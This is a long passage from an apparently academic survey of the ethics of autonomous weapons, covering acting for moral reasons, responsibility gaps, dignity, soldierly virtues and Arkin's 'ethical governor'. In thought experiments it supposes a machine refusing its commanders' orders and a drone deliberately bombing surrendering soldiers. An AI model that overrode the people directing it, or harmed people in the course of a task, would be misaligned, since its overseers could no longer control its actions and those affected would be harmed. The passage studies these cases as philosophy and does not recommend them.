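They support the first premise with two imaginary soldiers. The racist soldier fights in a just war and obeys the rules on distinction and proportionality, but he kills because he hates the enemy's race. The sociopathic soldier is defending his country against an invasion, and perhaps joined the army because he loves following orders. He gets no pleasure from hurting people, but he never sees the fact that an act would hurt someone as a reason against it. *Robot warfare* (Madock, 2024) describes him as killing indiscriminately, which would make the case much easier to judge. But he also obeys the rules in the original, which *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dombrovszki, 2021) quotes at length. Purves and his co-authors expect readers to feel that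 it would be wrong to send either man to war, and think a machine is like the sociopath.

Most people probably do feel this, but the men's motives may not be the reason. A commander who learned that one of her soldiers hated the enemy's race would worry about what he might do to prisoners when nobody was watching. The example rules out such abuse, but readers may still worry about it. To test whether motive alone matters, one has to imagine a racist who is certain never to harm a prisoner, however tired or angry he becomes. Sending him to war still seems distasteful, though it is less clear that doing so wrongs the people he lawfully kills.

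Motives can change what an act is, but this mainly affects what people should think of the person acting. In an example that Purves and his co-authors borrow, a man who gives Mary flowers to cheer her up is being generous, but he is being spiteful if he gives them only to make her boyfriend jealous. Even in the second case, it would be odd to tell him that he had a duty not to give Mary the flowers if she would enjoy them and nobody would be hurt.

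Just war theory traditionally requires those who take a country to war to have a right intention. Dombrovszki points out that Purves and his co-authors extend this requirement to everything a soldier does in battle, though they can cite Thomas Nagel and others in support. The extension is demanding, because a frightened conscript who shoots an attacker only to stay alive may not be thinking about justice.

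Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, argues that because ordinary troops are likely, but not certain, to act for the right reasons, it is better to deploy a weapon that cannot act for the wrong ones. He thinks only an idealised picture of troops would justify preferring them for their motives. Heller (2023) similarly argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with a human soldier who sees accurately and understands rationally. Purves and his co-authors anticipated part of this reply. They accept that some sociopaths will always get into an army, but argue that it is worse to adopt a policy of recruiting them in large numbers, and that buying autonomous weapons would be a policy of that kind.

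They do not think that the objection rules out autonomous weapons absolutely, and accept that it could be outweighed if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. One of them, Strawser, had argued in 2010 that commanders must not expose their soldiers to lethal risk when a less risky means would achieve the same good end, and all three find the corresponding argument for autonomous weapons compelling. Their objection therefore competes with a duty they accept, and they do not say how many lives would be enough to outweigh it. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a short paper forthcoming in *Res Publica*, challenges the claim that theirs is an argument in principle. They would reply that the objection never disappears, even when something else outweighs it.

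### Whether a machine could act for reasons

A functionalist will reject the third premise, that machines have no attitudes of the relevant kind. Sparrow had earlier imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and that "had reasons" for the attack (quoted in Simpson and Müller 2015, *Just War and Robots’ Killings*). Purves and his co-authors think Sparrow concedes too much here. On Donald Davidson's account of action, a person acts for a reason when a belief and a desire together cause what she does. On other accounts, she must regard some fact as a reason, or find herself thinking about it when she considers the act. Purves and his co-authors hold that a machine can meet none of these conditions.

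On Davidson's account, a drone could in principle act for reasons if it can have states that play the roles of belief and desire. Regarding a fact as a reason is harder to describe in terms of such roles, but a functionalist can do that too. The fact should carry more or less weight in the drone's decisions as circumstances change, and it should affect them in new situations as well as familiar ones. Madock agrees that machines have reasons, though he thinks those reasons would be hard to discover and not much like human ones.

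A cause of a machine's behaviour is not always a reason on which it acts. A thermostat switches on the heating because the room is cold, but the cold is not its reason for doing so. Acting for a reason is also not enough if it is the wrong reason. Purves and his co-authors say their objection fits the philosopher Julia Markovits's view that an act has moral worth when someone does it for the reasons that make it right.

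Engineers can apply that standard to a machine. Suppose two drones both spare a pair of farmers digging beside a canal. The first has found evidence that they are farmers and gives weight to their protected status. The second follows a rule never to fire near a canal. Testers could tell the drones apart by showing them farmers clearing a drain far from any canal, then two people burying a bomb on a canal bank. The second drone would get both cases wrong. It was right to spare the first pair of farmers, but its reason for doing so was unrelated to what made sparing them right.

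Functionalists who answer Purves and his co-authors in this way must also accept that machines can act for bad reasons. A network trained on the records of a prejudiced army might learn to treat a style of dress as grounds for suspicion and give less weight to the lives of people who wore it. It would resemble the racist soldier, though without his hatred. Young's argument would then fail, because Young assumes that the weapon cannot act for the wrong reasons. The objection would no longer apply to all machines, but an army would have to investigate the reasons on which each of its weapons acted.

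Those who think that only a being with feelings can act for moral reasons will reject all of this. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, find it plausible that robots will lack capacities that human moral decisions require, such as empathy.

### Whether the commander's reasons are enough

The people who deploy machines have reasons for acting even if the machines have none. Dombrovszki argues that because armies work through a chain of command, it may be enough for commanders to give orders with the right intention. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) also regards autonomous weapons as having goals that people gave them, so a weapon that attacks the wrong person has malfunctioned. It argues that states are obliged to deploy such weapons once the weapons obey the laws of war as well as the average system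 with a human in control, because using them would spare soldiers physical, psychological and moral risk.

The obvious reply is that the commander's reasons are too general. An officer who sends a drone over the road to stop bombers has a good reason to have it there. But she has never seen the two diggers, so she has no reason to kill them in particular. If someone must have such a reason, only the drone is in a position to have it.

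Killing in war probably does not require acting for moral reasons. An artillery officer who shells an enemy position may not know who is in it, and few people think he acts wrongly for that reason alone. Jenkins and Purves have themselves argued that a different objection of Sparrow's, about respect for the enemy, would count equally against cruise missiles. Sparrow's *Robots and respect* faces a similar problem, because its strongest objection requires that the robot does the killing, rather than the person who ordered the attack.

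Purves and his co-authors distinguish autonomous weapons from older ones on the grounds that only autonomous weapons choose whom to kill. Their argument therefore gives a reason against a hypothetical landmine that can tell soldiers from children and explodes only under soldiers, but that reason does not apply to an ordinary mine, which kills whoever steps on it. They accept this and add that the selective mine would still be an improvement, since it would spare civilians. But it is strange that enabling a mine to spare children should introduce any moral defect. It would be more natural to say that the people who lay the mine choose whom it kills, and that the selective mine lets them choose more carefully.

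In 2020, Purves and Jenkins, writing with Michael Skerker, offered a different account of the wrong, based on a kind of contract between combatants. By joining a war, a soldier gives up his right not to be attacked, but only with respect to other human combatants, who can weigh moral considerations and understand the value of a life. On this view, the enemy has given machines no such permission, which would explain why a commander's good motives are not enough to justify sending one. It is hard to show that real soldiers accept this contract, though. Conscripts often have no choice about joining, and a soldier who hoped to surrender might prefer to face a machine that reliably recognised a raised hand than a nervous young soldier.

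### Driverless cars

A driverless car whose brakes fail may also have to select which pedestrians to hit, and it will do so without moral reasons. Dombrovszki reports that Purves and his co-authors distinguish such cars from autonomous weapons by their purpose and by how often they make lethal choices. People build cars to make travel safer, and lethal choices arise only rarely and by accident, whereas autonomous weapons are built to make such choices and would make them continually.

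Dombrovszki is not convinced by either part. He says enemy combatants are legitimate targets, so only a weapon's accidental killings of civilians should count in the comparison, and there might be few of those. This misses the point of the racist soldier, who kills only legitimate targets. If his lawful killings are objectionable because of why he commits them, a weapon's lawful killings must count too. Dombrovszki's reply about purpose is better. In a just war, a defending army uses weapons to protect innocent people and restore peace, and these purposes are at least as good as getting to work safely. He adds that armies do not want weapons with a moral sense, so the likeness to a sociopath is "not a bug, but a feature". That explains why armies might build such weapons, but it is unlikely to reassure someone who finds the likeness disturbing.

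Another difference between the car and the weapon is that somebody intends the enemy soldier's death, whereas nobody intends the pedestrian's. But if machines have no intentions, the intention must belong to the people who sent the weapon. Anyone who distinguishes weapons from cars in this way therefore gives the commander's reasons the importance that Dombrovszki claims for them. Purves and his co-authors say they would not mind if their argument also ruled out driverless cars, since any machine that makes such serious decisions should have to meet a high standard. This is consistent, but if driverless cars prevented many thousands of deaths a year, only a very strong objection could justify keeping them off the road.

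Madock tries to refute the argument by imagining a war that nobody could object to. All the soldiers stay at home, and the two sides agree to have their machines fight in an area without civilians. Nobody dies, but the machines still do not act for moral reasons, so Madock thinks Purves and his co-authors would have to condemn the war. They would not, because their requirement applies only to matters of life and death, and this war involves none.

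### Producing results and acting

Followers of Aristotle have a more general explanation of what machines lack. Aristotle distinguished production (*poiesis*) from action (*praxis*). A shoemaker's work aims at a separate product, which a customer can judge without knowing anything about the shoemaker. Acting justly has no separate product. Its point is to act well, and it both expresses and shapes the person's character. Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, argue that machines can only produce. In chess the goal is external to the player and limited to the game, but moral goodness is inseparable from the agent and covers everything the agent does. A machine can choose the means to a goal set by its algorithm, but not the goal itself. On this view, a drone that spares farmers has produced a good result, as a good shoemaking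 machine does, but has not acted justly.

The argument about goals is weakened by Aristotle's own view that people deliberate about means, not ends, and acquire their ends largely through upbringing. Sison and Redín also argue that a machine cannot act ethically because it can never depart from its algorithm, but this is open to the same reply as the codifiability argument. Their point about character is stronger. For Aristotle, a just act must come from a settled disposition, and the person must know what he is doing and choose it for its own sake. Howard draws on the same tradition when he proposes to train good habits into weapons, but a habit supplies only the settled disposition. A network that spared the wounded because training had rewarded it for doing so would not obviously be choosing this for its own sake. A functionalist would ask what more such a choice involves, and could check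 whether the network continued to protect the wounded when doing so brought no reward.

In *When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing* (2017), Jenkins, Purves and Brian Talbot argued that moral duties and prohibitions apply only to agents, and that robots are not agents of the relevant kind, any more than avalanches are. They concluded that a robot should do whatever has the best consequences, even if it is wrong for people to live by that rule. But it may be wrong for people to build such a robot, because they are agents and the prohibitions do apply to them. They added that a maker who is unsure which moral theory is true may sometimes be right to build a robot that follows a theory she thinks is false.

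On this view, the 2015 argument gives little reason to object to the weapon itself. A drone that killed one farmer to save five would do what a robot should do, although an officer who did the same might act wrongly. Whether the officer may send such a drone depends on her own duties, including the duty never to direct an attack at civilians.

### Sparing people whom the law allows soldiers to kill

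A decision-maker's motives matter most in practice when killing is lawful but not required. Soldiers may generally attack even enemy combatants who are asleep, eating or retreating, but the law rarely requires them to. A weapon could therefore comply with every rule and still kill many people whom a decent soldier would have spared.

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer collects stories of soldiers who declined to shoot. George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, saw an enemy soldier run along the top of a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell had come to Spain to shoot fascists, but a man holding up his trousers seemed to him a fellow human being, and he did not fire. Walzer accepts that the rules of war allowed Orwell to shoot, but he thinks such refusals are close to the central idea behind those rules, because the soldier has recognised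 that his enemy is a person whose life matters as much as his own.

Biggar, a Christian ethicist, regards mercy and self-restraint as virtues that soldiers should cultivate. His reasons are partly theological, since he holds that all human beings are sinners who need forgiveness. But he also argues that a just war aims to stop a particular wrong and make peace possible, not to destroy the enemy, so an army should kill no more enemy combatants than it needs to. This moral requirement of proportionality goes beyond the legal rule, which concerns harm to civilians. Biggar therefore rejects Scharre's suggestion that autonomous weapons would be morally safe wherever there are no civilians.

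Suppose thirty enemy soldiers are asleep in a barracks, and their government is expected to surrender in the morning. A weapon that attacked every lawful target as soon as it found one would kill all thirty without breaking the law. A commander who cared about the soldiers' lives would ask what the attack would achieve. A test of legal compliance alone would not distinguish the commander from the weapon.

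Engineers could build in some restraint. A commander can order a weapon to attack only when an attack serves a stated purpose, and Howard notes that a robot can risk holding its fire in doubtful cases because it has no life of its own to protect. Engineers would be much less likely to think of writing a rule about a soldier holding up his trousers. A network that had learned from many cases of mercy might spare the running man, as Orwell did, and a functionalist could call this mercy if the network gave his life more weight than the law required. But an army might be reluctant to pay for a weapon that sometimes let lawful targets go.

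Human mercy is unreliable too. Walzer also tells of Robert Graves, who was sniping in the First World War when he saw a German soldier taking a bath. Graves disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who shot the German. A soldier who spares an enemy may also leave him free to kill someone the next day. Heller rejects objections to autonomous weapons that appeal to human soldiers' compassion, arguing that they compare the weapons with an idealised human.

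A machine without passions would not necessarily kill fewer people, even if soldiers are often cruel. Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, point out that systematic killing has accompanied some of the worst episodes in history, and argue that such violence can weaken restraint. A machine might lack the hatred that makes some soldiers kill when they should not, but it might also lack the reluctance that stops others from killing when they could.

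A soldier may not need to be on the battlefield to show restraint. Sparrow thinks that drone pilots cannot show real mercy, because they never meet their enemies. Biggar replies that seeing the enemy may be enough. Cameras can show a pilot the face of the person he is about to kill, and because the pilot is in no danger, he has time to hesitate. An army could therefore keep a person in charge of attacks that can wait, and still have a machine intercept missiles.

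Biggar does not rule out fully autonomous weapons, although he expects them to act imprudently. He thinks a graver threat justifies greater risks, provided that those who launch the weapons have faced the worst that could happen and are sure they could bear it. If they could not, he thinks they should not launch them, even if the alternative is defeat.

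## Responsibility, dignity and the machine as soldier

Suppose a drone that chooses its own targets kills two farmers, although the officer who launched it chose a well-tested weapon and gave it lawful orders. The farmers' families will want to know who is to blame. A responsibility gap exists when nobody can fairly be held responsible for a wrong. Some philosophers think such weapons would regularly produce these gaps, and that this is reason enough not to use them.

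### Machines that learn

Matthias (2004) starts *The responsibility gap* from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the user through an operating manual that describes what the machine will do. A woman who burns her house down with a candle is responsible because everybody knows what candles do, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

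Machines that learn do not fit this scheme. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that photographs the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and steers around ground that resembles the difficult stretches. It then drives into a hole. The operator did not command it to go there. The programmer chose a sound method, and the rover was acting on data it had gathered on Mars. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be responsible. His other examples include a lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and strands an executive for half an hour, and a robot dog that learns that galloping saves its battery and then injures a child.

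He thought better engineering would not remove such errors, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some. He also thought society could not realistically give up these machines, so it would have to find a new way of assigning responsibility.

The examples show that nobody could have predicted the particular error, but people can be responsible for errors they foresee only in general. The dog's manufacturer knows that the dog will try out new gaits in homes where children live, and could limit its speed. Matthias himself allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without proper warnings. The gap should also be narrower for weapons, because an army can turn off a network's learning before it deploys the weapon. Some of the gap would remain, since the network could still make mistakes in situations nobody tested.

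### The programmer, the commander and the machine

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who should stand trial when an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who are surrendering. He stipulates that the aircraft did not malfunction. It understood the situation and had reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or that it wanted revenge for other robots. A human pilot who did this would face war crimes charges.

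The programmers of an autonomous aircraft are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the army that the aircraft sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted the risk. The aircraft can also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow thinks blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do.

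Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands off target. Sparrow accepts this for existing weapons, whose autonomy makes them only somewhat unpredictable, but rejects it for weapons that really choose their own targets. Armies expect these weapons to be more reliable than shells, so the weapons' autonomy cannot just be a larger margin of error. The officer's orders influence such a weapon without determining what it does, and the more it chooses, the less fair it is to punish her for its choices.

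The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow holds that an agent can be responsible only if people could punish it. An army could dock a robot's wages, lock it up, send electric shocks through its damage sensors or destroy it, but he argues that none of this would be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that people found morally compelling. A dead soldier's relatives would not be satisfied to hear that the robot's gears lacked oil or that it could no longer play chess online. People would have to be able to pity the robot for its suffering, and they would owe it recompense if it turned out to be innocent. Sparrow believes that no machine will ever meet this standard.

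He thinks the gap matters because a just war requires somebody to be answerable for each death. An army that kills with nobody answerable treats its enemies like vermin, and the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He tolerates occasional accidents that are nobody's fault, but not a weapon that typically causes them. Blaming the commander anyway would be unjust to her.

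Sparrow thinks that requiring a person to approve every attack would only postpone the problem. Combat is getting faster, and enemies will attack the communication links between weapons and their operators. Even a pilot who makes the final decision may rely on a computer to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones.

The weakest step in this argument is the assumption that nobody else can be responsible for what an autonomous agent does. If a sergeant shoots prisoners, and his captain knew that he had done so before and did nothing, both are guilty. International law holds commanders responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent them. The sergeant's full autonomy does not excuse the captain, so the aircraft's autonomy cannot by itself excuse the officer who sent it. But she might still be innocent if she had no way of knowing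 what it would do.

### Negligence and tolerable error

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but not mature enough to be responsible for killing. Simpson and Müller use the same comparison against him. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in and around Uganda, and Simpson and Müller think Kony and his adult lieutenants are plainly responsible for the killings those children carried out. They argue that it is negligent to give people tools they are not competent to use, as it is to let a learner drive off alone, and that an army that sends out a half-competent robot is responsible for the same reason.

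For simpler machines, whose goals the programmers have fixed, Simpson and Müller borrow an idea from engineering. No bridge can withstand everything, so somebody must decide what loads, temperatures and earthquakes it has to survive, weighing the cost of extra strength against the danger to life. They call the required reliability the tolerance level. If the bridge collapses in conditions it should have survived, an engineer, an inspector or a user is responsible. If it collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is. Some products are judged only by their overall record. If a malaria drug is allowed to cause hallucinations in up to one patient in 1,000, a single hallucinating patient does not show that it has failed.

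Weapons would need a tolerance level too. Governments would set it, engineers would build to it, and commanders would use the weapon only in the conditions it covered. If the level allowed one attack on a non-combatant for every hundred on combatants, some civilians would die with no one to blame. Simpson and Müller accept this on two conditions. A force that includes the robots must put the enemy's civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as the technology allows.

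Reducing total deaths would not be enough, because the distribution of risk matters too. Suppose 20 million people each have a one in 500,000 chance of dying from some hazard, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy halves everybody's risk, which leaves 20 expected deaths. Another cuts the risk to one in 19 million for 19 million people but raises it to one in 100,000 for the remaining million. That policy leaves only 11 expected deaths, but the remaining million can object that they were put in more danger to make others safer. A third policy removes the risk for half the population and halves it for the rest, which leaves 10 expected deaths and makes nobody less safe. Simpson and Müller think robots could work like the third policy. Soldiers who stayed at home would face no risk, and the enemy's civilians would face less than before.

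Anyone who applies this test should count the risk from the whole war, not just from each strike. If robots halve the danger to civilians in each operation, but the army carries out three times as many operations because it no longer fears losing soldiers, the total danger rises by half. The idea of a tolerance level also does not cover Sparrow's aircraft, which did not malfunction. For that case, Simpson and Müller have to rely on the charge of negligence, but an army that had tested the aircraft thoroughly might not have been negligent.

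### Responsibility for giving the order

Himmelreich (2019) argues that commanders control whether autonomous weapons cause harm, because the harm depends on the orders they give. His claim covers only cases in which the commander could have avoided the risk by not deploying the weapon. A killer who lets chance choose between two victims is still responsible for the death, even if he hoped the other would die. Himmelreich's argument requires the weapon to decide only in the thin sense that a driverless car decides to stop at a red light. He deliberately sets aside what the commander must know to be responsible. That question is crucial in Sparrow's case, because the commander could not fairly be blamed for a massacre she had no reason to expect.

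Leveringhaus (2022) argues in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* that the people who launch an autonomous weapon cannot know exactly what it will do at a given moment, but they know it may behave in ways nobody foresaw, and they impose that risk on everyone in the area. Leveringhaus adds that states can make amends even when no official is at fault. The United States, for example, paid compensation after Staff Sergeant Robert Bales left his base without permission and shot Afghan civilians. Such payments may help the families, but they do not establish who did wrong.

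Better records would make it easier to establish what a commander should have known. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii, argues that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, and that software can log the information it considered and the options it rejected. This is an advantage over a soldier's memory, but a log of a neural network's inputs and outputs does not always explain why the network chose as it did.

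In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2015) propose that an officer could accept responsibility in advance, in exchange for the prestige of her post. This partly answers Sparrow's objection that it would be unfair to blame her, since she would have agreed to it. But people cannot become guilty just by agreeing to be, even though they can agree to pay for damage that somebody else causes.

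### Tools and deputies

In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018), Michael Robillard denies that the weapon is an agent. He thinks the idea of a weapon that makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them is incoherent. If the decisions belong to the people who designed, built and deployed the weapon, there is no separate agent between them and the killing, and so no gap in responsibility. But young children make genuine decisions for which they are not fully responsible, so the combination is not incoherent in general. And if a thousand engineers each wrote a harmless piece of the program, an inquiry could not determine which of them did wrong just from the fact that the weapon's decisions are theirs.

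MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, accepts that a robot can be a kind of agent. He points out that people constantly delegate tasks to others they do not directly control. Legislators write laws, the police enforce them but cannot change them, and a private has different duties from a corporal. Since nobody has to master the whole of morality, a robot would only have to perform its own role as well as a fallible human does. Sending a robot into battle is then much like sending a soldier, which law and morality already regulate. The comparison fails after a crime, however, because a court can try a disobedient soldier but cannot usefully try a robot that is less than a moral agent.

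These replies make different assumptions about what the weapon is, so some of them would fail if it were a full moral agent.

| Reply | What the weapon must be | If it were a full moral agent |
|---|---|---|
| Simpson and Müller on tolerance | A product whose goals people have fixed | The reply would fail, because the weapon could choose its own goals |
| Simpson and Müller on negligence | Something not competent enough for its task | The army would be negligent only if it had reason to doubt the weapon |
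| Himmelreich on command | Anything that carries out orders | The commander could share responsibility with it |
| Champagne and Tonkens on accepting responsibility | Anything an officer agrees to answer for | The officer could still agree |
| Robillard on tools | Not an agent | The reply would fail |
| MacIntosh on deputies | Something that can perform a role | The reply would be stronger, because the deputy could answer for itself |

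Someone who holds that the weapon is a moral agent cannot also rely on Robillard's reply. An army might still be tempted to use both views, praising the weapon's judgement when seeking permission to use it, then calling it a mere tool after it has killed the wrong person.

### Whether the dignity argument condemns artillery

Some critics would object to autonomous weapons even if someone were held responsible for every death. The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that a human being must consider each decision to take a life. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in 2013 that a person has to make the decision and bear its moral burden. On this view, a machine that kills the right person still denies him the consideration he is owed as a human being. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow bases a similar objection on the relationship that ought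 to exist even between enemies, in which each recognises the other as a person.

Leveringhaus tests the dignity argument by comparing autonomous weapons with ordinary ones. A programmer who sends an autonomous weapon to kill enemy combatants has already decided that combatants in that area are to die, and the weapon selects only which of them it hits. A soldier who fires a mortar at enemy positions does not choose his victims individually either. They die because they are combatants who happened to be in the area he fired on. If the mortar does not violate their dignity, Leveringhaus sees no reason to think that the autonomous weapon does.

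A critic might answer that a soldier firing a mortar, unlike a machine, understands what it is to lose a life. Leveringhaus replies that NATO's pilots over Kosovo released their bombs at given coordinates from 15,000 feet without seeing the people below, and he doubts that the value of human life was uppermost in their minds. He accepts that some ways of killing are too cruel to use even on combatants, such as burning a man to death when a bullet would stop him, but that objection applies to flamethrowers whether a person or a machine aims them.

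If the dignity argument requires a human being to consider each victim individually, it also rules out mortars, high-altitude bombing and every shell fired at a map reference. A pacifist could accept this, but few other critics of autonomous weapons would. If the argument requires only that someone who values human life order the attack, it permits artillery, but it also permits an autonomous drone launched by such a person.

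A possible requirement between these two is that the person who orders an attack should know roughly who will be there when the weapon strikes. A mortar shell lands soon after the order, in a place somebody chose. A drone may circle over a district for six hours, and by then farmers may have come out to open their ditches. But this difference is one of degree. The requirement also counts against a shell aimed at yesterday's coordinates, and hardly at all against a drone that searches a single trench for one minute. It is a reason to limit how long and how widely a weapon may search, whether or not dignity is at stake.

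A functionalist can also reply that if a machine could give a man's life proper weight before deciding to fire on him, the man would have received the consideration that the dignity argument requires. Defenders of that argument would then have to explain why the consideration must come from a human being.

Leveringhaus prefers an argument about the power to refuse. Soldiers have often held their fire out of pity or mercy, even under orders to shoot. An unsupervised weapon attacks once it finds a target, so nobody can revise the decision to kill. The objection doesn't apply to artillery, because a gunner can refuse until the moment he fires. But Leveringhaus admits that saving enough lives could justify giving up the possibility of refusal, since enemy combatants have no right to be spared.

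He concludes that autonomous weapons are not uniquely repugnant, but that using them would usually be reckless because they are unpredictable. An autonomous submarine might mistake a refugee boat for a warship. A robot once hit by a stone thrown by a child might learn to treat children as threats. The weapons may also be hard to switch off after the war, which would make them like landmines that can seek out targets. These dangers arise even if an army programs its weapons to attack only tanks and ships. The dangers depend on how reliable and controllable a weapon is, so better engineering could reduce them.

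### Risk and the soldier's virtues

According to one traditional view, soldiers may kill each other because each is a danger to the other. An army that protected its own soldiers completely would then lose its justification for killing, a problem Paul Kahn called the paradox of riskless warfare. Rebera and Wood (2025), in *Virtues and Rules in War*, think there are good grounds for rejecting Kahn's strong claims. His argument would also forbid an army to use artillery that outranged the enemy's, and an army whose soldiers are safe may still have civilians to defend.

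Another worry is that soldiers who run no risk do not need the traditional military virtues. In 2013 Sparrow argued that pilots who fly drones from thousands of kilometres away need no physical courage and cannot show loyalty by sharing danger with their comrades. Other writers conclude that such soldiers should rely mainly on rules, partly because they have the time and calm to think.

Rebera and Wood reply that following rules well still takes practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters morally in a situation and decide well. They also argue that new weapons change what virtue requires without making it obsolete. The Church condemned the crossbow in 1139, but soldiers were still brave and merciful after it spread. Many of Ukraine's drone pilots work close enough to the front to be in constant danger, and Rebera and Wood cite their conduct as evidence that the old virtues still matter.

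Rebera and Wood's argument concerns the people who operate weapons, but it also bears on whether machines could replace them. If rules were enough for a pilot in no danger, a machine that followed the same rules might do equally well. If Rebera and Wood are right, the machine would need something like practical wisdom. It might not need courage, since, as Howard noted, it has no life of its own to protect.

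### The functionalist's dilemma

In *Licensed to Kill*, Gounaris and Kosteletos ask what would follow if autonomous weapons were moral persons. Armies might have to treat them as soldiers, who have the rights of prisoners of war if captured and face court martial if they disobey. Gounaris and Kosteletos are sceptical, and direct much of their argument against Daniel Dennett's defence of HAL, the computer that kills a spaceship's crew in the film *2001*. Dennett pointed out that Deep Blue's programmers could never have beaten Garry Kasparov at chess, so the victory belonged to the computer. By the same reasoning, HAL could be responsible for its killings. Gounaris and Kosteletos object that this treats the programmers as coaches and the computer as a player, which is what Dennett has to prove. Even if he is right about the victory, being guilty of a killing requires more than winning at chess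 does.

Functionalists who think that a machine could be guilty face a dilemma, which Sparrow noticed in 2007. If a machine could suffer as his account of punishment requires, people would have to care about its destruction as they care about a soldier's death. "Our machines would have become our soldiers", he wrote, and armies would have lost their main reason for building them. The difficulty can be set out as follows:

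1. Any autonomous weapon is either a full moral agent or something less.
2. If it is a full moral agent, it may be entitled to refuse orders, and its army may wrong it by sending it to fight.
3. If it is something less, it cannot bear responsibility for killing.
4. So no weapon can both take responsibility for killing and be used simply as a weapon.

Human soldiers have a duty to refuse plainly unlawful orders, such as an order to shoot prisoners. A machine with full moral agency would have the same duty, and it might also conclude that the whole war was unjust. MacIntosh observes that understanding law includes knowing that one should sometimes break it. A machine with this understanding would restore the power to refuse that Leveringhaus values, but a commander could not count on it to attack. If engineers removed its ability to refuse, they would also remove part of what made it a moral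 agent.

An army could also wrong such a machine by building it for war and giving it no other life, whereas a conscript usually has a home to return to when his service ends.

The simplest response is to accept that autonomous weapons are less than full moral agents and to leave all the responsibility with people. A functionalist can say this about present weapons, which may lack the states that moral agency requires. But then nobody can defend delegating decisions to these weapons on the grounds that the weapons will be responsible for them.

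A more ambitious response is to separate moral agency from moral patienthood. If Semler is right that a moral agent need not feel anything, and that only beings with feelings can be wronged, a machine could be responsible for a killing even though sending it to be destroyed would not wrong it. Sparrow would object that nobody could punish the machine. But a machine that cannot suffer could still explain its decision, admit that it was wrong, try to repair the harm and accept the loss of its authority to fire. This goes beyond accountability in Floridi and Sanders's sense, because the machine would have to understand what it had done wrong. Taking responsibility in this way would not satisfy relatives who wanted the killer to suffer.

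Building a machine that cannot be wronged solves only half of the problem. A soldier who refuses to shoot prisoners does so for the prisoners' sake, and the machine would have the same reason to refuse. Many followers of Kant would also deny that a rational machine could be incapable of being wronged, because they hold that coercing or deceiving a rational agent wrongs it, whether or not it can feel pain.

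Engineers might instead build a machine that always wanted to fight, but this may be no better than bringing up a child to want nothing else, which would wrong the child. On Gudmunsen's account, a machine is also not autonomous if its designer is the source of its actions, so it could not be responsible for them.

A functionalist could also deny that responsibility is all or nothing. People often hold a sixteen-year-old responsible for lying but not for signing a contract. Likewise, a machine might be responsible for checking whether a hole joins an irrigation channel, while the commander remains responsible for deciding that this check is enough. MacIntosh's division of moral labour fits this proposal well. But after a mistaken strike everyone might blame somebody else's part of the job, so an army would have to settle before the launch who is responsible for what.

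Finally, one could accept the dilemma and refuse to build weapons that might be full moral agents, on the grounds that it is wrong to create someone in order to send him to war. Engineers would then have difficulty knowing when to stop. If they followed Véliz, they would watch for signs of feeling. Semler's view would require them to watch also for a machine that understood why killing was wrong but felt nothing.

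## Systems built to make moral decisions

The systems researchers have built to make moral decisions are far simpler than a machine that might refuse an order on moral grounds. Some check proposed actions against written rules, and others learn from examples of human judgement. The most detailed such design for a weapon comes from Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech, who hoped to make robots that would obey the laws of war more reliably than soldiers under stress. He proposed the project to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and, according to Communications of the ACM, received a three-year grant of $300,000.

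### The parts of Arkin's architecture

Arkin (2009), in *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, calls the result an artificial "conscience" for a robot. It has four parts:

1. Ethical behavioural control builds legal limits into the routines that produce the robot's ordinary behaviour.
2. The ethical governor examines each lethal action that those routines propose, and blocks it if it fails a test.
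3. The ethical adaptor restricts the robot's weapons after the robot has done unexpected harm.
4. The responsibility advisor tells the people who deploy the robot what they are taking responsibility for.

Arkin's team wrote prototypes of the governor, the adaptor and the advisor, and ran them in MissionLab, a program for planning and simulating robot missions. The aircraft, the weapons and the people on the ground were all simulated.

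In his essay for Dakota Digital Academy, Howard calls the part that blocks unlawful fire the "Ethical Adaptor". Arkin calls that part, which applies rules before a strike, the governor, after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. Arkin's adaptor is a different part that reacts to what a strike has done.

### The test for a lethal action

The governor sits between the software that chooses an action and the hardware that carries it out. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe it in terms of sets. P is the set of all the responses the robot could make, and one of its subsets, E, contains the permissible lethal ones. When the robot proposes a lethal response ρ, the governor acts as follows:

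If ρ ∈ E, carry out ρ. Otherwise, carry out ∅ or a permissible alternative.

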